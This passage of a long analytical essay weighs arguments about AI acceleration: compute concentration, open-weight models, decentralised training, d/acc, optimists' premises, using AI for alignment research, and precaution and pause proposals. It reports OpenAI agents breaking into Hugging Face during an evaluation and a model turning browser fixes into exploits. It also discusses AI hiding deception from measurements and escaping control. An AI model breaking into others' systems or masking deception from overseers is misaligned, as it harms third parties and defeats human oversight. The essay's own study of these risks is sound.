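They argue that a central authority would do worse because it has to steer a chaotic system with crude models and incomplete information. Total surveillance wouldn't fix this, since officials would still need models simple enough for people to understand. A hierarchy also copes badly with corruption at the top. They also cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. Central control tends to make everyone behave alike, so they expect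 it to slow improvement.

The founders disliked control early on. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript on diyhpl.us, Verdon recalls that they bonded over mocking "those that seek to control our lives".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience and named Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no planner can collect it. Andreessen lists central planning, regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among his enemies. He also thinks that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) identifies this fear of slowdown and overregulation as what accelerationists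 share.

The part of their case that concerns power goes roughly like this:

1. The main danger with AI is that a few people will control it.
2. Regulation and slowdowns give control to governments, or to the companies that help write the rules.
3. Free and fast development spreads AI among many competing people and firms.
4. So people should develop AI freely and as fast as they can.

Someone can accept all of this without caring about thermodynamics. Only the third step matters for the means test, which checks whether advice depends on something the argument condemns.

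### Who owns the machines

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Google owns the most, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's compute to chips Google designed.

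The supply of chips is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's ownership figures cover the products of five companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Most of these companies only design chips and rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, to make the most advanced ones. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

Few newcomers could afford to join them. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the biggest data-centre companies would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

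Governments help as well. The United States subsidises chip factories, including TSMC's in Arizona, under the CHIPS Act of 2022. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI wanted the government to do much more.

The fastest way to better AI currently depends on a handful of enormous companies with state support. An accelerationist who wants maximum speed has to want those companies to build quickly, which seems to fail the means test. Relying on them also makes the accelerationists' worst fear easier to bring about. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that governments can regulate frontier AI fairly easily as long as a few big companies train it in large data centres. A president who wanted to take charge of AI would have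 to deal with only perhaps half a dozen companies.

Andreessen could answer that regulation causes the concentration, because big companies can afford lawyers and small ones can't. This surely happens in some industries, but the price of chips is a more obvious cause here. The five companies' share of compute rose by eight percentage points in under two years, while the United States had few binding rules on frontier AI.

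### Several rivals are not one controller

A better reply is that Andreessen condemns institutions that escape competition, and the big AI companies plainly haven't escaped it. "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", he writes, and the market for frontier AI has several strong sellers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading labs was using in December 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

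| Lab | Compute used (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1,743,000 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1,583,000 |
| **Anthropic** | 1,190,000 |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 996,000 |
| **SpaceXAI** | 615,000 |

No lab dominates. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of the competitors' shares. For the labs' compute, the sum is about 0.22, which is what about 4.5 equal labs would produce (1/0.22 ≈ 4.5). The five labs used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly two fifths of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide that month. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's rules can go to Google or Anthropic, and no single chief executive can decide what AI will be allowed to do.

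This reply defeats the claim that accelerationists are building what they fear, but it doesn't show that speed disperses power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Labs can also rent from competitors, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, which runs its own lab. Much of the world's compute is still outside the top labs, but Epoch AI expects that the labs' share could become much larger within a few years.

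Andreessen also argues that the benefits of technology spread widely whoever owns it, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create. If AI follows this pattern, the public will benefit greatly. But people can get most of the benefit from a technology without having any say over it. Everyone in a town may gain from cheap electricity and still depend on one company to supply it.

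Fisher's theorem is also less helpful to Verdon and bayeslord than they think. Suppose that half of an industry's compute belongs to firms that grow by 20% a year, and half to firms that don't grow at all. The industry grows by a factor of 1.1 in the first year. The variance between firms is 0.01, and because the faster firms end the year with a larger share, the next year's factor is:

1.1 + 0.01/1.1 ≈ 1.109

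Variation speeds up growth, as they say, but after 20 years the growing firms own more than 97% of the compute, and the variance has fallen by about 90%. Competition reduces the variety it depends on unless new firms keep entering. A start-up can still enter cheaply by building a product on another company's model, but training a frontier model is very expensive.

### Published weights and falling costs

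An accelerationist can concede that training is concentrated and point out that the trained models can still be widely held. In 1500, many more people could own a book than could afford a printing press. Developers of *open-weight models* publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A user who has downloaded one can keep it, whatever its developer or a government later decides.

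These models are close behind the best closed ones, though estimates vary. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and judged it about eight months behind.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can't have trained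 their models on the answers. For cyber capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in August (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026), and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October.

Catching up also takes much less computation than leading. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train it. Its more speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a 2025 finding that a model small enough for a home graphics card can match frontier models from a year or less before.

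This is the accelerationists' strongest reply, and it holds for most purposes. A student or a small company can now own what only a few labs could offer last year. But that access depends on somebody continuing to pay for training and give away the models. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, which publish them for their own reasons and can stop. Alibaba, for example, published many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service.

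Donors and governments pay for some of the others. In September 2026 the nonprofit Marin project began training a model with 535 billion parameters, which its partner describes as the largest fully open run ever. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena thanks the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation for the compute. Jen-Hsun Huang runs Nvidia, the leading chip designer. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model about twice that size using shared public computers in Europe. Both projects spread AI more widely, but one relies on Huang's generosity and the other on the state, rather than on the free market Andreessen favors.

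A lag of several months also matters more for power than for ordinary use. It makes little difference to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a race to superintelligence. If AI progress has doubled in speed, as METR's calculation from Anthropic's figures suggests, a four-month lag now covers about as much progress as an eight-month lag used to.

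### Training over the internet

If many people could train a frontier model together, nobody would need to rely on gifts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between two ways of spreading the work. In the first, a large company divides one training run among several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how this could work with a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres and using 10 gigawatts. This would disperse the buildings but not their ownership. The second way, which could disperse power, is for volunteers and small firms to pool their chips over the internet.

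Slow connections are the main obstacle. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

Developers have found ways around the problem. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each participant train alone for 30 steps, then share an update compressed to less than 1/146 of its original size. Anyone with the right hardware could join. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead split their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages, and each participant's machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Although machines joined and left throughout, the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional one.

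These runs are tiny by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as:

6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text a model is trained on. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the rule includes only the active ones. The table applies the rule to three decentralised runs, including INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, and to Marin's donated run.

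| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pluralis-8B** | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| **INTELLECT-1** | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| **Covenant-72B** | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| **Marin** | 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% that Lidin and colleagues measured for Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2 70B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but would find it a little old-fashioned now. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports a later run that trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* puts that run's speed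 at about 65% of a centralised run's. But the Orion run used just 48 chips in five American data centres, and Macrocosmos has not yet opened the project to everyone.

Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about 5-fold, which shrinks the gap between them by a factor of four each year. It calculated that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years at those rates, but it doubts the trends will hold, because someone has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. A network as large as Bitcoin's, with around $30 billion of equipment, could do much better. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

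The projects are also less free of central control than they sound. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rules out nearly everyone, and Clark counts only about 20 participants. They exchanged updates through one company's storage service, Cloudflare's. In *Agora*, a single program called the Authorizer controls which machines may join.

Covenant-72B also ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to contribute computing power. Its developer, Covenant AI, left the network in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Covenant AI's accusation that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, really controlled the network. Steeves denied part of the charge, saying he had no power to suspend the payments in question (The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*).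 Covenant AI had already published the model's weights, so the dispute didn't take the model away from anyone who had downloaded it.

### Accelerating defence first

Some accelerationists can avoid the means test because dispersed power isn't their ultimate goal. Jezos and bayeslord want intelligence to grow and spread to the stars, and they don't particularly care whether it is human. That aim gives them no reason to object to giant data centres if those turn out to be the quickest route. This version of e/acc is consistent, but it has little to offer people who joined because they didn't want anyone to control their lives.

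Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, wants power dispersed but doesn't trust faster technological progress to disperse it. In "My techno-optimism" (2023) he proposed *d/acc*, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to choose which technologies to accelerate, and to favour those that make defence easier than attack, without putting anyone in charge. His examples include air filters that reduce the spread of disease, encryption, secure software, and systems that let social network users correct misleading posts.

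This repairs the weak third step of the accelerationist argument, which assumes that fast development disperses power. Buterin instead asks whether each technology does. A classroom air filter protects children even if only a few companies train frontier AI. Frontier AI doesn't automatically qualify for acceleration.

This repair creates a new problem, because a technology can be decentralised without being defensive. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, but they have to get a fix to millions of people before an attacker exploits the flaw even once. Supporters of d/acc have to decide whether publishing such a model is good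 because it spreads power or bad because it helps attackers.

In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), Buterin preferred making people legally liable for harm done with AI, but he also described a much more centralised fallback that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies. That would give a few officials extraordinary power, and on its face it fails the means test as badly as anything in e/acc. Buterin's safeguard is to make the approval all or nothing, so that officials couldn't put themselves or their friends ahead by shutting down one country's chips and leaving another's running.

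### If nothing can stop it, why campaign for it?

Accelerationists often write as if their victory were certain. Jezos and bayeslord describe e/acc as following the "will of the universe" and expect higher forms of intelligence to win out naturally. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses the movement of presenting technology as an inevitable force to which human dignity must give way. A simpler objection is that if the outcome is inevitable, it doesn't need a movement to bring it about.

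Ancient philosophers knew this objection as the *idle argument*. Cicero gives it in *On Fate*. Suppose you are ill and fate has already settled whether you will recover. Whichever outcome is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate and still thought the argument was bad. He answered that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them. If Laius was fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he would have had him whether or not he slept with a woman. Likewise, you may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, so the fact that you will recover doesn't mean you would have recovered without treatment.

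Verdon and bayeslord can give the same answer, that perhaps AI is bound to accelerate and their campaign is part of how it will happen. They write that e/acc should help the process along, so their campaigning is coherent.

But this answer makes inevitability much less useful to accelerationists. If acceleration depends on what its supporters do, it may also depend on what its opponents do, and nobody can tell the opponents in advance that they are wasting their time. An advocate of a pause can use Chrysippus's answer too, and suppose that AI is fated to slow down because people campaigned for a pause. To tell opponents that resistance is useless, an accelerationist has to claim that AI will accelerate *whatever anyone does*, but then his own efforts are useless too, and regulators are harmless. Andreessen doesn't think regulators are harmless, since he calls deaths that AI could have prevented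 "a form of murder".

A more careful accelerationist might say that advanced AI is inevitable and that campaigning affects only when it arrives. This is coherent, and a few years could matter enormously to someone with a disease that AI might cure. But anyone who thinks a campaign can bring AI forward should accept that another campaign could delay it. Even if physics favours intelligence over millions of years, we can't infer from that whether the United States and China could agree to go slower for the next ten.

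It also doesn't show that acceleration would be good. One reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe, and instead explains to her how her body will enrich the soil.

The idle argument doesn't apply to Andreessen's version of accelerationism. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and near the end of his manifesto he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined". Lonsdale, another investor, sees Verdon's movement as a cultural counterweight to pessimism in a society that tends to build towards the stories it tells. If he is right, that movement makes sense for the same reason. If the future is open, both accelerationists and people who want AI to slow down have good reason to campaign.

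## The claim that AI will transform everything but endanger little

Campaigning for faster AI makes sense only if AI will do more good than harm, and many optimists think it obviously will. They expect AI to transform medicine, science and work, with only minor dangers. Critics suspect that these optimists imagine a much weaker AI when they assess the dangers than when they assess the benefits.

### Two optimists

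In June 2023, a few months before his manifesto, Andreessen published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". As Shin (2023) reported, he thought AI was quite possibly "the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created". In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he dismissed the fear that AI might kill us, because AI "doesn't have goals" and is "not alive". He compared it to a toaster. But he also wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it, a risk that toasters do not pose. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply by someone who also wants the West to win, points out that the importance of winning shows how powerful AI will be.

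Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has made similar claims more recently. In May 2026 he said that AI would revolutionise health care, transport, retail and finance, that it gives people "superpowers", and that making it safe was "no different than making an airplane safe" (transcript of the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, 2026). In July he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). In September he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 (Hong, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, 2026).

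When Becky Quick interviewed Huang in May and asked whether AI was a weapon, he replied that everyone in the audience needed AI and that none of them should have a nuclear bomb. But needing something doesn't make it harmless. Farmers need ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which terrorists have used to make bombs.

### The missing premise

The premise test is whether the optimists' own assumption, that AI will be extremely capable, implies that AI is dangerous. That assumption alone doesn't imply danger. Vaccines, for example, have saved an enormous number of lives, but it would be hard to use them to conquer a country.

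AI is less like a vaccine because its benefits come from general abilities. Huang himself explained that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can search for security flaws because it can write, test and debug code. A hospital could use that ability to repair its software, and a criminal could use it to break in. If AI's benefits and dangers both grow with its abilities, an optimist needs another premise to explain why the benefits would be large and the dangers small. The table lists three possible premises.

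| Premise | Dangers it would reduce | Dangers it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has no aims of its own** | AI turning against people | People using AI to do harm |
| **AI stays controllable** | AI turning against people, and many accidents | Harm done by whoever controls it |
| **AI spreads slowly** | Sudden job losses, and accidents in hospitals or banks | Attacks by people who adopt it quickly |

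The optimists' argument is therefore incomplete but not self-refuting. The critics' charge is also a little unfair to Andreessen. He sees AI as a very powerful tool with no aims, which is a consistent view and fits his fear of China. The important question is whether any of these premises is true.

### Aims and control

Andreessen argues that AI has no aims because it isn't alive. A chess program isn't alive either, but it will still take its opponent's queen to win the game. Safety depends on whether a system finds and carries out harmful steps towards some goal, wherever the goal came from.

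OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face during their test in July. Andreessen could reply that people had set the agents a task and that the agents had no grand plan of their own. That may well be true, but the agents are still not much like toasters.

Huang relies more on the argument that AI can be controlled. Quick objected to his comparison of AI with aircraft because an airplane "can't decide to fly itself into the ground". Huang answered that chatbots' guardrails had improved greatly in two years. He said that engineers can't foresee every malfunction, so companies have to let people use their products and then fix whatever goes wrong.

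Hong (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that in October Nvidia itself was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents. But learning from failures works only while the failures are survivable. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied crashes, and even the worst crashes killed hundreds of people rather than millions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation of AI fails half as often as the last, but each failure does ten times as much damage. The expected damage then grows fivefold per generation, or 625-fold after four. Huang can therefore be right that guardrails keep improving and still be wrong about the danger, if the damage per failure grows faster than the failure rate falls.

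Huang doesn't always sound as confident as his 0% figure. He told CBS in the same September interview that concerns about AI safety were legitimate. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

Huang may be assuming a limit to how powerful AI can become, since he also thinks that "god AI" is a myth (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*). His position would then be consistent, because AI could revolutionise retail without being able to overpower humanity. But an optimist who takes this line has to give up any benefits that only a superintelligence could bring. He also needs a reason to think that AI will stop improving after it can revolutionise retail but before it can overpower humanity, and a very good reason if he wants to put the risk at zero.

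### Slow benefits and fast attackers

Andreessen expects AI's largest effects to come later, and he thinks many of the biggest barriers are institutional. The summary of his June interview, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, mentions regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. If those barriers give society time to deal with the dangers, they also delay the benefits. Huang would find it harder to appeal to such a delay, because he says the number of people who want to use AI has grown about a hundredfold.

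In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the delay and compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They divide the process into four stages: developers improve AI's abilities, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better AI can't remove all of them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

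Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. They therefore pass the premise test more easily than Andreessen or Huang. They don't promise a transformation next year and then assume everyone will have decades to prepare for the dangers.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't rely on slow adoption to prevent every danger, though. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A hospital might spend years approving a new system, while a hacker can start using the same model the day it comes out. Slow adoption can therefore delay the benefits more than the attacks, which is the opposite of what the optimists' argument requires. The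 journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument but is much more worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. His view seems to reverse the optimists' asymmetry, and it is consistent because attackers can use AI before most organisations adopt it.

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on defence to deal with misuse. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids test their software, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

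Huang also relies on defence, but his version is cruder. He wants swarms of cheap open-source models to protect computers as white blood cells protect the body, and he argues that defenders will win because there are more companies and "more front doors" than attackers. More front doors also give attackers more chances. If 1,000 organisations each have a 99.9% chance of stopping an attack, the chance that all of them stop it is:

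0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Society can cope with an occasional burglary, so this is tolerable for ordinary crime. It would be a terrible record against biological weapons.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more careful and admit that the US government has done little of the work their approach requires. Their optimism depends on governments doing much better.

The evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's economics better than their account of risk. Thompson noted that American unemployment was below 5% and growth had been about average, as they would expect. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while deployed to do a job for a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that letting a swarm of agents reach another company's computers is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. Even so, the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and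 banks did not protect Hugging Face.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, makes a related objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It thinks the most aggressive users, above all the AI labs, determine how quickly AI matters. Labs face little regulation, know how to use AI and have a strong incentive to use it to build better AI. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research strengthens this objection.

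Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a self-improving AI would run into limits outside the lab. Drug trials, for example, take time and need people who agree to take part. These limits would probably slow the benefits, but harms such as breaking into another company's computers don't depend on drug trials. *AI is not normal technology* adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

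### Confidence from unpredictability

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero, and that research might settle the question. They also argue that estimates of the probability have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

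The AI Futures Project interprets this as advice not to focus on such risks, though it admits that Narayanan and Kapoor make no explicit recommendation. It compares the two with people who said in early March 2020 that forecasts of a Covid pandemic relied on too many unproven assumptions. Those people were right about the assumptions, but that didn't make it safe to wait, because we can't say a risk is small if we can't estimate it.

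People who expect disaster sometimes face the same problem in reverse. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. Skeptic quotes him calling this "the obvious thing that would happen". He also thinks people can't foresee what a superintelligence would do, so a critic can fairly ask how he can predict the outcome.

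Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. For example, a beginner playing chess against a strong program can predict that he will lose, even though he can't predict the program's moves. If he could, he would play as well as it does.

This reply answers the charge of inconsistency. But the beginner knows the program is trying to win, while nobody knows what a superintelligence would try to do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise, that almost any goals it might end up with would lead it to kill everyone. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any goal would want resources that people need to live, and that few goals would make it care about leaving us enough.

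Even if they are right about the range, the result depends on how training selects from it. Suppose that of 1,000 possible aims only one would leave people alive. If training picked an aim at random, the chance of disaster would be 99.9%. But if training made the safe aim 1,000 times as likely as any one of the others, the chance of survival would be:

1,000/(1,000 + 999) ≈ 50%

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training gives developers very poor control over an AI's aims. The Hugging Face attack gives them some support, since OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack another company. But breaking into a company's computers is very different from wanting something that requires everyone to die. I think the evidence makes their premise worth taking seriously but doesn't justify near-certainty, though Huang's 0% is at least as hard to defend.

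### Using AI to align AI

Many people who think we can't trust advanced AI also want AI to do much of the research on how to make it trustworthy. This seems to plainly fail the premise test, like a company asking an accountant it suspects of fraud to design its next audit.

It can be reasonable to ask someone you don't trust to add up a column of figures, because somebody else can check the total. The plan to use AI for safety research needs a similar premise, that people can check the research even if they don't trust the AI. It also helps if the AI doing the research is weaker than the AI it is meant to make safe. The AI Futures Project thinks that methods for controlling untrusted AI suit systems close to human ability and could give people time to find something better, but it doesn't expect them to contain a superintelligence that wants to escape.

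The question is becoming urgent. If AI can soon do much of a lab's research, as Anthropic's November announcement suggests, it can presumably do much of the safety research too.

Some of that research is easy to check. If an AI proposes a way to stop a model from flattering its users, researchers can count how often the model flatters them before and after, so they don't have to trust the AI. But somebody also has to decide which research is worth doing, and there is often no way to score that decision. If people leave it to the AI, they have to trust the AI's judgment.

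Using AI for alignment research is consistent as long as people can check the results. But an AI could learn to hide its deception rather than stop deceiving, and the measurements might look the same in both cases. Developers who rely on AI for this work need ways to tell the difference that don't depend on what the AI says about itself.

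## Pauses and precautions that could raise the risk

Developers who can't tell whether an AI is deceiving them could stop building more powerful ones until they can. Critics argue that a pause could cause the disaster its supporters fear. Lawyers and philosophers have debated the same problem for decades, mostly over pollution, pesticides and nuclear power.

### Weak and strong precaution

Under the *precautionary principle*, governments should act against serious threats before scientists have proved the threats are real. In its weak versions, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments endorsed a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the weak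 versions useful truisms. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate any activity that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The danger has to be scientifically plausible, but little evidence is needed to show that. Some strong versions also require anyone proposing an activity to prove that it is safe.

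Sunstein's main objection is to the strong version of the precautionary principle. He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between", because there are risks on all sides. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which prevented accidents partly by making new nuclear power stations extremely hard to build. But if power companies burn coal instead, the smoke kills people, so the strong principle forbids coal as well.

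Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider one danger at a time. Someone afraid of flying may not think about the risks of driving instead. People also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The precautionary principle seems to give them an answer only because they leave out some of the risks.

### Can a precaution pass its own test?

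The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by restricting it, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). As Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), summarises the proposal, it applies only when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows how likely the possible outcomes are.
2. The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
3. It costs very little.
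4. Any alternative might end in catastrophe.

People should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called *maximin*. Sunstein comes fairly close to this in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a later chapter of his book, where he accepts maximin for catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to.

Steel thinks Gardiner has made the problem too easy. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, nearly any sensible rule would recommend it. A pause in AI development is a much harder case, because it might not prevent a catastrophe and would certainly require giving up a lot.

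Steel rejects two other repairs. One is to require a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies, but this doesn't help if the evidence that the precaution is harmful also reaches that level. The other is to judge a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. For example, a surgeon prescribes antibiotics as a precaution against infection, not against the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that a hospital deciding when to prescribe antibiotics should obviously consider resistance.

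Steel's own solution, which he calls *consistency*, is that a version of the precautionary principle can justify a precaution only if the same version doesn't also rule that precaution out. The test is reflexive because it applies the argument for a precaution to the precaution itself. If several precautions pass, he adds, people should prefer the cheaper ones.

One version of the precautionary principle would restrict anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Climate change could plausibly cause one. Steel argues that an effective carbon tax couldn't, since it would reduce world output by only an estimated 1 to 3.5% by 2050, so this version would allow the tax. It is much less likely to allow a preventive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush defended in precautionary terms, because a war can also be a catastrophe.

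In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson objects that Steel never explains what counts as a catastrophe or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

The argument that developers should stop because AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe passes Steel's test only if stopping couldn't plausibly cause one too. Critics of a pause think a pause could cause one in at least four ways.

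### From a six-month pause to a ten-year slowdown

In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published an essay called "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI". She complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, often because they imagined only extreme measures. Researchers could instead decline to work on the most dangerous projects, for example, and funders could support something else.

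Grace also listed valuable technologies that people have held back for years. In one of her examples, the American drug regulator blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for about three decades, although strep A kills around 500,000 people a year. This is good evidence that societies can restrain a technology even when its benefits are large, and an alarming example of the harm a precaution can do.

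Three months later, an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that the world was unlikely to agree on a pause that achieved its supporters' goals. Even if it did, she thought the institutions needed to enforce the pause would make a permanent global tyranny too likely.

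Advocates have since designed more elaborate proposals with such objections in mind. The most detailed is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its recommendation Plan A, and it works roughly like this:

1. Each country declares its AI chips, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Companies can still run existing ones.
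2. Training resumes slowly. Frontier companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*First look*, 2026).
3. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily destroy them. America's go to Mongolia and China's to Canada.

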